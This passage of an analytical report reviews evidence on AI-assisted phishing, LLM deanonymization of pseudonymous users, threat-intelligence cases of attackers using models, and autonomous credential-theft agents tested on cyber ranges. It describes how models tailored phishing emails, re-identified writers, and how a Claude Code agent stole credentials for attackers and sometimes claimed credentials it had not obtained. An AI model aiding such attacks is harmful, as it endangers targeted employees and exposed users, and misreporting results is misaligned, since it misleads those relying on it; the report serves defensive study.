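| All with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |
| No public information | none sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Among people with public information, tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a ratio of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.5). Tailored emails therefore very probably did better, but the data fit poorly with the claim that tailoring "almost triples" the click rate. The ratio is 1.9 when calculated from emails sent instead of emails delivered. Two earlier training campaigns at the university, both using generic password emails, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, so 5.9% also looks like a more typical baseline than 3.9%.

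Even the 1.8 may not be due to personal details. The tailored emails were mostly about academic opportunities, and neither generic email was. The advantage over the survey invitation alone, which 6.8% of people with public information clicked on, is so small that it could be chance. The experiment needed a third generic email inviting everyone to the same conference. The experts' email in the 2024 test was roughly that, and it did as well as the researched ones.

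### What the extra clicks are worth

The software took about 45 seconds per email. Writing 4,010 emails cost around $120 ($100 for computing and $20 for searches), or 3 cents each. Elsewhere the paper gives $150 for 3,310 emails, or 4.5 cents each. At 3 cents per email and a 10% click rate, each click cost about 30 cents. The person needed 700 minutes for 24 clicks, or 29 minutes per click, which would cost nearly $10 at $20 an hour. Neither per-click figure includes the cost of building the software or turning a click into a credential.

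How much the higher click rate helps an attacker depends on how many people would do as victims. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With ten recipients, the chance of at least one success is 45% for generic emails and 67% for tailored ones. With 50, it is 95% for generic emails, so tailoring can add very little. Czybik and colleagues argue that tailoring is attractive because a single compromised account is often enough to get into an organisation. But an attacker who would accept any account at a large university hardly needs to research anybody. Research is more useful to an attacker who needs a login from a four-person payments team.

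### Why the people with most information clicked least

Personalised emails had a click rate of 6.3% among people with long profiles, half the rate among people with short profiles, although the researchers had expected richer profiles to produce more convincing emails. That was barely above the 5.5% rate for generic emails. People with short profiles also clicked on generic emails at a rate of 5.5%, which suggests that those with long profiles weren't simply warier of phishing, but each 5.5% figure comes from only ten clicks.

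Czybik and colleagues think that the models handled long profiles badly. With only a few facts to work with, a model repeated them, and the email was short and specific. With many, it paraphrased, left out concrete details and drifted from the person's actual interests. They support this with three measures of how closely the wording matched at different stages:

| Measure | Short | Medium | Long |
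|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of profile to source text (60th percentile, scale of 0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Share of profile's words that reappear in the email (median) | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Emails with very little overlap in main topics | 65% | 62% | 70% |

The explanation is plausible, but these numbers support it only weakly. On the first measure, medium profiles were much closer to long ones than to short ones, yet people with medium profiles clicked about as often as those with short ones. The second measure barely changes, and it is biased against long profiles because an email of a given length can repeat only a limited number of words. 17% of a 700-word profile is 119 words, while 18% of a 400-word profile is 72, so the emails based on long profiles may have contained more personal detail. The third measure does separate the long profiles from the others, but by only a few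 percentage points.

The paper does not rule out other explanations. People with long profiles may be disproportionately senior academics, who get many unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore them. The software may also have lengthened some profiles by merging two people with similar names, an error the researchers noticed in some cases. They sorted people by profile length, which is only a rough guide to how much is publicly known about someone.

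If the human writer's emails also did worse with well-documented people, the recipients would be the more likely cause. The paper doesn't break down those 24 clicks, and there may be too few of them to tell.

### Which details make a pretext convincing

The Braunschweig software used whatever it found, so that experiment couldn't compare one kind of fact with another. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, September 2026) added facts in a fixed order. The researchers asked 180 working adults in the US for their workplace, name, job title and responsibilities, and for a coworker's first name and a project the two shared. GPT-4o used these answers to write up to eight phishing emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants, who knew the emails were simulated, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open its link, or investigate,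 delete or report the email.

| Facts available to the model | Average rating out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last level differed clearly from the first in how many people said they would click. Staff pages often list names, job titles and responsibilities, but usually not a current project or the colleague who shares it, at least outside universities. An attacker might therefore have to talk to somebody to get the facts that helped most.

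At the top level, 300 of the 358 emails came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would click on 47.3% of these. The study's figures imply that they would have clicked on about 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is lower than the rate for emails that mentioned only the workplace. The way the email used the coworker may therefore have mattered more than the amount of detail. But GPT-4o chose the sender in each case, so those 58 emails may have been worse in other ways too. Francia and colleagues warn that they can't separate the effect of the sender from that of the added facts.

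People also reported the more detailed emails less often, with reports falling from about 25% of all responses at the lowest level of detail to 16% at the highest. A report can alert a security team to protect everyone else, so a tailored email might help an attacker even when its recipient ignores it.

About a third of participants' comments on personal details gave them as a reason for suspicion, usually because the details were vague or wrong for the person's job. One email mentioned lesson plans to someone who didn't write any. All the facts had come from the participants themselves, so the model introduced these mistakes when it elaborated on correct information. An attacker relying on web searches would also get some of the facts wrong. Participants were much more negative about what the emails asked for than about the personal details. Several treated any request to confirm a password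 as a sign of phishing, and it is hard to steal credentials without making such a request.

The percentages don't predict how many people would click in practice. Almost a third of participants said they would click on the least detailed emails, while in Braunschweig about 4% of people clicked on generic ones. The survey also included no genuine emails, so it can't show whether people would tell them apart from phishing emails.

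### Why the 2024 test found 54%

Automated emails got 54% of recipients to click in the 2024 test by Heiding and colleagues and 10% in Braunschweig. Much of the gap probably comes from what recipients expected. The 2024 volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they expected messages that matched their interests, while the Braunschweig employees had just been told to expect phishing. Generic emails also did worse in Braunschweig, where 5.9% of people with public information clicked, compared with 12% of the 2024 control group.

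The tools also started with different information. The 2024 agent had each volunteer's university and field, while the Braunschweig software had only an address and five search results. It also used much weaker models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the 2024 emails. Claude's emails seem to have needed little editing. In the 2024 group where people could correct the emails before sending, they changed the text of 48%, but three-quarters of the changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two.

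The results are closer than they look when each study's click rates are compared with its own baseline. The 2024 emails had 4.7 times the click rate of the control email, but the control email received only three clicks, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 14. That range overlaps with the Braunschweig interval of 1.25 to 2.5, so tailoring could have roughly doubled the click rate in both studies.

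The two studies also have seemingly conflicting results on whether a model can match a person, but the results come from different comparisons. In the 2024 study, the human experts wrote one general email for their whole group. In the Braunschweig study, the person researched each target using the same sort of web pages as the software, and did more than twice as well. Nobody has yet run the Braunschweig comparison with one of the best models of 2026.

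### From a username to a name

The Braunschweig software needed a work address to find someone. People also write online under pseudonyms, and those posts may be more useful to an attacker than a staff page. The 2023 Reddit test showed that a model could infer facts about the writers of such posts, but it did not name them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, published in February 2026, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues used models to identify pseudonymous writers.

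The researchers needed people whose identities were already public so that they could check the answers. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn page in their profile. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and anything else that directly identified them. An agent with web access then tried to identify the person from the summary, and could decline to answer.

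It named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for 86. (These add up to 337, so one person is unaccounted for.) The two measures are:

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

recall = 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name. That is far more than the 3 cents for a tailored email, but still trivial for an attacker interested in a particular account.

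Lermen and colleagues also tried the agent on three smaller groups:

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 90% | 67% |
| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 25% |
| Scientists interviewed about AI | 33 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 27% |

Many people in the career group were hard to find because they wrote about ordinary software problems without mentioning an employer or project that would set them apart from thousands of others.

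An attacker interested in a company would more often work in the opposite direction, starting with a named employee and looking for that person's pseudonymous account. The researchers tested this with 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system summarised the profiles and accounts, drew up a shortlist of similar accounts for each person, compared them in detail and gave a confidence score. Accepting only the most confident matches, it found 45% of the accounts at 99% precision. The Netflix method from 2008, adapted to facts such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the detailed comparison, without which the system found 4.4% at the same precision.

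People who write more are easier to match. In another test, the system tried to link users' comments on Reddit's main film forum with their comments on smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it linked 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Why typical accounts would be harder

The 338 Hacker News users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they had no reason to hide their workplaces or professional interests in their posts. Even with the links removed, their posts differ from those of someone trying to stay anonymous. The editing also left in employers, universities, home cities and colleagues' names. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, so 67% probably overstates the recall an attacker would get.

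They are more confident about precision. They argue that a careful system should make no more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about these, and that its answers would therefore be reliable in any setting. The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the premise is true. Suppose the agent made the same 25 mistakes on 338 harder profiles but identified only 34 people correctly. Its precision would be

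34 / (34 + 25) ≈ 58%

An attacker could respond by demanding more confidence, at the price of even lower recall.

Precision also falls when many of the people searched for have no account to find. In the main tests everybody had one, which wouldn't be true of a company's staff. The paper gives a formula for this, which in simpler notation is

precision = *mt* / (*mt* + *mw* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

Here *m* is the share of people who have an account among the candidates. For those people, *t* is the chance that the system picks the right account and *w* the chance that it picks a wrong one. For everyone else, *f* is the chance that it names an account anyway. With invented values of 50% for *t*, 2% for *w* and 5% for *f*, precision is 96% if everybody has an account among the candidates and 52% if only one person in ten does.

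The researchers tested this on Reddit histories split into an older and a newer part, as if each user had left one account and opened another. They added 5,000 users who had no match because the other part of their history was missing. They report that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the system could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

This claim needs more evidence than 5,000 users can provide. In a million searches at that rate, 100 people would have a match and the system would find nine. To reach 90% precision, it could make only one mistake across all million searches. A system that made no mistakes on 5,000 users could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. That would mean around 600 mistakes per million searches and a precision under 2%. The result for people who have a second account is much better supported.

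### Identified by a conversation

The interviewed scientists are the only people in these tests whose names the researchers didn't already know. Anthropic had published transcripts of 125 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked scientists how they used AI in their work, after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues picked 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and gave the agent a profile built from each transcript. The agent named 11 of them. The researchers counted nine as correct, because the other two transcripts contradicted the named scientist's record.

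Lermen and colleagues had no list of participants to check against, so these nine matches are careful judgements. The 82% precision is based on only 11 answers, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 95%. An earlier attempt on the same transcripts, by Tianshi Li, identified 6 of 24. Lermen and colleagues describe their result as 50% more matches, but they also tried more transcripts, and the success rates are almost the same, at 27% and 25%.

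The interviews were about the scientists' work, and describing it was enough to identify some of them, even though nobody in the interviews was trying to get a name. Someone who obtained a chatbot's conversation logs, or ran the chatbot, might be able to identify some of its users in the same way. The 2025 trial of chatbots built to collect personal information missed this risk because it counted each disclosed fact separately. A few harmless facts can together identify one person.

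Scientists are again unusually easy to re-identify, because they publish papers under their own names and a description of a research project can lead directly to one. An accounts clerk who tells a chatbot about a difficult month-end is harder to identify, because her description fits many people's work and probably no public document connects her with it.

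## 2024 to late 2026: what investigators have seen attackers do

Because attackers don't publish their methods, most of what is known about their use of language models comes from the companies that run the models, which can examine what customers type, and from security firms that investigate break-ins. Both groups use "reconnaissance" to mean either studying people or scanning computers for weaknesses or stored passwords. Either can lead to a stolen credential, but an agent that is good at scanning servers may never have looked up an employee.

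The cases also differ in how much the model did. It might answer the attacker's questions, write messages or code, or carry out steps of the attack itself.

### The first disclosures

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five hacking groups linked to the governments of China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. A North Korean group, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet and others call Kimsuky, had asked about think tanks and experts on North Korea and used a model to draft text suited to spear phishing. An Iranian group, Crimson Sandstorm, had used a model to write phishing emails, including one that posed as a message from an international development agency and another that tried to lure prominent feminists to a website the group had built. The Russian group's questions were about satellites and radar and had little to do with studying people.

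In these cases, attackers used the models for advice and writing. Neither company reported that a model had contacted a target or that its use had led to a stolen credential, and Microsoft had not seen attackers develop any particularly new techniques with the models.

In October 2024, OpenAI described an Iranian group, Storm-0817, that had used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani cybersecurity professionals into Persian. The group had also asked for help with a program to collect data from Instagram, and seems to have tested it on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. The attackers still chose whom to research, and used the model to read about those people more quickly.

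Similarly, Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience* reported that at the start of 2025, state-backed groups were using models mainly to save time, for example by drafting phishing messages in several languages. They had largely failed to get past the models' safeguards or gain new offensive abilities.

### Google's cases of attackers studying people

Google has since published the most detailed cases. Its Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hackers and can see how they use the company's Gemini models. The table below draws on the November 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 editions of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Names beginning with UNC are Google's labels for groups it has not fully classified.

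| Edition | Group | What it wanted | What it used the model for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | APT42 (Iran) | Answers from databases of personal data | Building a search tool; writing phishing material |
| November 2025 | UNC1069 (North Korea) | Cryptocurrency and login details | Writing lures; attempting a fake software-update notice |
| February 2026 | UNC6418 (unknown) | Email addresses and credentials for particular accounts | Searching |
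| February 2026 | Temp.HEX (China) | Details of individuals, some in Pakistan, and of separatist organisations | Compiling information |
| February 2026 | APT42 (Iran) | Official email addresses and a credible reason to make contact | Searching; devising false identities and stories |
| February 2026 | UNC2970 (North Korea) | Job roles and salaries at defence and security companies | Searching and summarising |
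| May 2026 | Unnamed | Staff hierarchies in finance, security and human resources | Compiling information |
| May 2026 | Unnamed | The exact computer a particular person used | Searching, including for photographs |

In all eight cases, the model gave attackers advice or wrote material for them. Google doesn't describe the model contacting a target in any of them, or report that anyone gave up a credential as a result.

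UNC6418 provides the best evidence that such research leads to attacks. The group used Gemini to look for these accounts, and soon afterwards Google saw it target all of them in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The evidence for Temp.HEX is weaker, because Google saw the group attack similar targets in Pakistan shortly after its research, but not the people it had researched.

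APT42's method in the February report resembles the 2023 experiment on British members of parliament. The attackers themselves gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for an identity or scenario that would get the person to respond, whereas a program fetched the biographies in the experiment. An agent could have done more of this work, judging by the profiles one built from web searches in 2024, but Google doesn't describe APT42 using one for it.

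UNC2970 often poses as a corporate recruiter, and job titles and salaries would help it write a believable offer. A real recruiter would ask a model for the same information. Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledges that the activity blurs the line between ordinary professional research and reconnaissance. A provider can therefore learn little from the wording of such a request and needs some other reason to suspect the user. As a result, published cases probably overrepresent groups that investigators were already following. A criminal with a new account who asked who runs a company's payroll department would be much harder to notice.

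The unnamed attackers who wanted staff hierarchies were looking for people with wide access to systems or sensitive data. The request about one person's computer was more unusual. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that attackers often gather such details before an attack designed for a particular device, so this attacker may have planned to break into the computer without deceiving its owner.

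APT42 also tried to build what it called a "Data Processing Agent" to turn ordinary questions into database queries, so that a user could find the owner of a phone number, follow someone's travel or list people with a trait in common. Linking a number to its owner is a form of re-identification, but the tool searched records, not the open web, and its most obvious use is surveillance. Google closed the accounts involved. At the start of the same November 2025 report, Google said that attackers had moved beyond using AI just to save time, mainly because of new malware, but it classed the APT42 case with its earlier findings about productivity.

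The next reports suggest that this part of attackers' work changed little. Kahan (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site ynet, describes the open-source intelligence and tailored phishing attributed to APT42 in Google's report of 8 September 2026 as familiar activities. The group's use of models to build infrastructure for attacks was new. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Russian group, UNC5792, experimented with models in bots that monitored Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities. The bots needed less human effort than a chat with Gemini, but Google did not connect them to stolen logins.

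### Conversations that end in a request for a login

In the 2025 trials, chatbots got people to reveal personal facts and install an app. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that attackers use models in a similar way, to keep up believable conversations over several messages before sending anything malicious. It calls this "rapport-building phishing", but doesn't cite a particular conversation. The closest example is APT42's request for a false identity, which was preparation for making contact.

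Check Point, an Israeli security company, described a fuller case in June 2025. An Iranian group that overlaps with APT42 wrote to Israeli journalists, cybersecurity experts and computer science professors by email and WhatsApp, posing as assistants to technology executives or researchers. The first messages contained nothing malicious. After gaining the target's trust, the attackers sent a link to a fake Google login page that could also capture one-time codes. Check Point thought the attackers had probably used AI to help write the messages, because the text was well structured and had no mistakes. A fluent writer could have produced the same text, so this doesn't confirm that they used AI.

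The same month, Google described a Russian-linked group, UNC6293, that posed as US State Department staff and spent weeks gaining the trust of academics and critics of Russia. It then persuaded them to create and share app-specific passwords, which let a program into a Google account without a second proof of identity. A thief who has one can therefore avoid multi-factor authentication. One target, the British Russia specialist Keir Giles, handed some over after a series of emails. Google did not say that a language model wrote the messages.

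Attackers have kept using the technique since it was publicized. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (August 2026) describes several groups that seek app-specific passwords, trick people into granting outside programs access to their accounts, or deliver malware. All of them seem to want control of the target's account.

Investigators have directly observed models helping with long deceptive conversations, but in schemes to get money. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered the company's Claude models to romance scammers for writing emotionally convincing replies. People still ran the scams, and insiders interviewed for the romance-baiting study described the same arrangement.

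None of these cases combines a long conversation, confirmed use of a model and a stolen login. Attackers may have combined all three without anyone noticing, since there is no reliable way to tell from a reply that a model drafted it. A group that wants the accounts of a few dozen experts on Russia might not bother with a model, because it can have a person write to each of them. Automation would be more useful to criminals who want to hold thousands of such conversations, though trafficked labour may still be cheaper for them.

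According to Mitchell, Google reported in September that it had not seen attackers successfully deploy interactive AI bots in live influence campaigns, which try to sway opinion. This offers a little evidence about credential theft, since a bot seeking passwords would also need to hold a conversation with strangers. But the two kinds of attacker want different things from the conversation, and the finding covers only what Google could see.

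### Agents that take credentials from machines

Almost all the evidence that models act for attackers comes from attacks on computer systems. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The agent scanned for vulnerable systems and collected credentials from the networks it got into.

Three months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The agent stole real credentials but sometimes claimed to have obtained ones that didn't work. A false credential is easier to catch than the wrong facts in the profiling experiments,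 because the attacker can test it.

Anthropic later used the ATT&CK catalogue to compare this campaign with other misuse of its models. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity fitted existing categories. The espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic rated medium risk. It stood out because an agent coordinated the steps, and ATT&CK had no entry for such coordination.

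Google's best-known case appeared in its September 2026 report. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, reports that an attacker, probably seeking money, broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and set up a group of agents there. The agents scanned for weaknesses, collected credentials and dealt with errors without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. The attacker obtained thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, planning, building and running the campaign took less than six hours.

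Google also found an exposed server running a separate system called Recon. CyberInsider reports that its dashboard could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Many of these credentials belong to programs rather than people, so the figure is not a count of individual victims.

The published accounts contain no sign that either system studied the people whose credentials it collected. Both resemble the infostealers and bulk thefts that already supplied criminals with passwords, except that agents did more of the work. Mitchell quotes Google describing the six-hour campaign as a move from passive infostealers to "offensive agentic harvesting". If agents make credentials easy to collect, some attackers will have less reason to research an employee, but others may have more, because using a stolen password often requires a one-time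 code, which attackers can persuade people to reveal.

In the same report, Google described a Chinese-linked espionage group that tried to use Gemini to design an agent for scanning networks, but did not get beyond trying to build it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report had described a suspected Chinese-linked attacker using agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. The agents looked for weaknesses in the companies' systems, and Google doesn't mention any research on staff.

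### How new the attacks are

Accounts differ on what Google's September report said about autonomous attacks. Riley writes that Google had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider writes that Google had not seen attackers run systems that found and exploited unknown software flaws from start to finish. The second claim is much narrower, because it would not rule out an agent that carried out an entire attack using known flaws or stolen passwords. According to both accounts, a person set up the six-hour campaign.

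By autumn, Google was describing the change more strongly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, warned of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using agents designed for penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a system with its owner's permission. Another edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November and subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", said attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous frameworks made up of several agents.

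Eight days later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a more measured assessment. It had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

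The two positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Google's threshold concerns how much of an attack agents carry out, while the UK agency was describing the kinds of attack it saw, and an agent can carry out most of an attack that uses only old techniques. According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers had said in September that the six-hour campaign was significant for its speed and independence, not for any new hacking technique. Anthropic's comparison with ATT&CK supports the same conclusion.

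They differ more in what they imply for a defender. If agents leave too little time for a human response, a company may need automated defences, and Google sells them. On the day of its November report, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which discusses the shift to autonomous attacks alongside Google's defence product. This is a reason to look at the cases before the titles, though it doesn't make the findings wrong. The UK agency has no product to sell, but it has a standing interest in getting organisations to take basic security measures, and its sample is limited to the attacks it learns about.

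Research on people could become a greater threat even if the methods are "not novel." Looking up an employee and inventing a reason to call her is an old method, but making it faster and cheaper could expose many more people. The UK agency's statement was about AI-assisted hacking in general, though, and didn't include a figure for how many attacks began with someone's personal details.

### What investigators can and cannot see

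A provider sees the research but usually not what follows. It may know that a customer asked who works in finance at a large company, without knowing whether anyone later phoned those people. Investigators called in after a break-in can recover the phishing email and trace the login, but they can't recover the research because it happened on somebody else's computer.

*AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) lists six ways in which ReliaQuest, a security company, found attackers using AI, including mass phishing, smoother writing and fabricated identities. The list does not include research on victims. This may mean that attackers seldom use models for it, but ReliaQuest starts from the incident and so would rarely see such research. The company inferred AI use from signs that AI had produced the phishing pages and code, and it concluded that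 AI had not fundamentally changed how intrusions work.

Such clues vary in strength. In May 2026, Google judged with high confidence that criminals had used a model to develop an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid login, so it would have made stolen passwords more useful. Its code contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score, which a human programmer would have little reason to include. Check Point's inference from error-free writing is much weaker, and will weaken further as ordinary people use models to write emails.

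Google runs a widely used model and email service and also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. This unusual combination let it follow UNC6418 from its searches to its phishing campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that in late 2025 it saw direct and indirect links between misuse of Gemini and real operations, which improved its understanding of how one carries over into the other. Even so, it does not report the outcome of most of its cases.

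Attackers can also avoid model providers by running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Riley reports that UNC6508, a suspected Chinese-linked group, appears to have run such models inside cloud systems it had broken into. No model provider had a record of its prompts. The Braunschweig experiment also used open-weight models, so a criminal would not need a commercial service to do the same work.

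Stolen and resold accounts cause a different problem, because a buyer can do research under the legitimate owner's name and the provider's records may then point to the wrong person. Prices for AI service accounts more than doubled on underground markets during 2026, according to Mitchell's account of the September report. The trade has also made logins for these services worth stealing in their own right.

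Sellers' advertisements do little to fill these gaps because, as with CyberLover in 2007, they show only what someone hoped to sell. In its November 2025 survey of criminal forums, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that almost every notable AI tool on offer was advertised as supporting phishing. Some were also advertised for "research and reconnaissance", but Google describes that feature as summarising cybersecurity concepts and general topics, which is very different from profiling a named employee.

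It is also unclear from the reports how common the practice is. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that it was now safe to assume all attackers use AI in some way and have benefited from it, but that assumption covers everything from translation to malware. He also told The Record that comparing countries was difficult, since Iran and North Korea had adopted AI early for social engineering while Chinese groups were developing various uses for agents. Counting closed accounts wouldn't show how common the practice is, because one account may belong to a group that attacks hundreds of people and another to someone who soon gave up.

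An agent's role may be hardest to detect when the attacker phones a help desk. Suppose a criminal runs an open model on a home computer, has it collect an employee's office, start date and manager's name from public pages, and then personally calls the help desk to get the employee's login reset. The model's provider has no log, the employee receives no message, and the recording of the call contains only a human voice. If the company later discovers the reset, its investigators will know that the caller had the right answers but may not be able to tell how the caller found them.

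## 2025 to 2026: reconnaissance in studies of autonomous cyber-offence

In a test, researchers can record every command an agent runs and every message it sends, which investigators of real attacks can almost never do. Developers and governments use such tests to find out how much of an attack a model can carry out alone. Most of the tests focus on breaking into computers and barely cover gathering information about people, though in one case an agent started researching people without being asked.

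### How evaluators divide up an attack

Google DeepMind proposed one of the more detailed schemes. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used seven stages defined by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin:

1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing a malicious file, link or program.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
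4. Exploitation: using a weakness to break in.
5. Installation: gaining a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: directing the compromised machine from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, such as copying data.

Unlike the MITRE catalogue, this list has no separate stage for stealing credentials. Rodriguez and colleagues put the discovery of network credentials under reconnaissance.

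They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, skill or money from attackers, because a model that makes one of these stages easier changes which attacks are practical. The bottlenecks they named for phishing were gathering information about the target, making the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it. They expected AI to help with the first by quickly collecting and analysing open-source intelligence.

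To check their list of bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and the 2013 breach of the retailer Target. The experts assumed a typical Google security specialist would do the work without AI. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven of the 13 attacks, meaning it took at least 10% of the resources. On average, it took 19% of the resources and cost $44,800, compared with 36% and $206,700 for weaponization. At the $500,000 salary the researchers assumed, $44,800 would pay for about 22 working days.

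The paper presents these averages as covering only the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck. That can't be true of all the shares, since four of the seven stages average less than 10%. The seven shares add up to about 100%, so they are probably averages over all 13 attacks. If so, eliminating the cost of reconnaissance would make attacks like these only about a fifth cheaper.

The saving would be much larger for spear phishing. In the 2024 email test by Heiding and colleagues, researchers working by hand spent about 70% of their time on each target gathering information. The experts' estimates also don't separate research on people from research on machines, and an attack on a power grid may need a lot of research on machines.

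### What the DeepMind test measured

Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 hacking challenges. Each required the model to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using no more than 30 commands. It solved 11 challenges. Its success rate was 11% on information gathering and reconnaissance, 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities and 40% on operational security, which includes avoiding detection. The model is now far behind the best ones, so its scores matter less than what the challenges covered.

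The paper counts open-source intelligence as a reconnaissance skill, but the reconnaissance techniques it lists as covered are scanning, gathering information about computers, exploring the web, mapping networks and finding network credentials. None of these clearly involves studying a person. The 11% therefore seems to measure mostly research on machines, even though the framework identifies research on the target as a bottleneck for phishing.

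The researchers' examples of real misuse, drawn from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, show a similar balance. Only one of the seven examples from the reconnaissance stage is plainly about people. In it, someone wanted to understand a public database of an organisation's staff.

Flags also make scoring easy, because a program can check whether the model found the right text. No equally simple check exists for how well a model researches people. Volunteers know they are in a study, and an invented employee has no past for an agent to research unless somebody writes one.

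Xu and colleagues also organise their survey of agents in security by the stages of attack and defence, and they believe they are the first to do this for the whole cycle. They list social engineering as both an offensive use of agents and a threat to them. They consider defences for language models themselves well established, but work on interaction between agents, in which they include the social engineering of agents, largely exploratory.

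### The UK's hardest cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test attack or defence skills. An agent on a range has to connect many steps, whereas a flag challenge may test only one or two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built several ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

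*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a much harder range, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), AISI built Zero Energy to test whether models could discover and use a path that nobody had planted.

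*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test of credential theft. The agent started on a computer that was equipped for security testing and connected to the network, but it had no login for the company's Windows systems. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research division. That credential would give control of the division's Windows systems.

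Two OpenAI models succeeded every time they completed a run, and an older one never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

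The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. But all 23 successes were against the same network, Zero Energy, so they are limited evidence that these models could beat any well-defended company.

The agents also started with more access than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because of a technical conflict with the simulation. This is an important limitation because the goal of the test was to obtain a credential.

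### No employee to deceive

The range had no real users, and the task did not require an agent to look up an employee, write a convincing email or call a help desk. The work Zorz describes drew on network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. A model could therefore pass this test without being able to find out who holds a particular job in an organisation.

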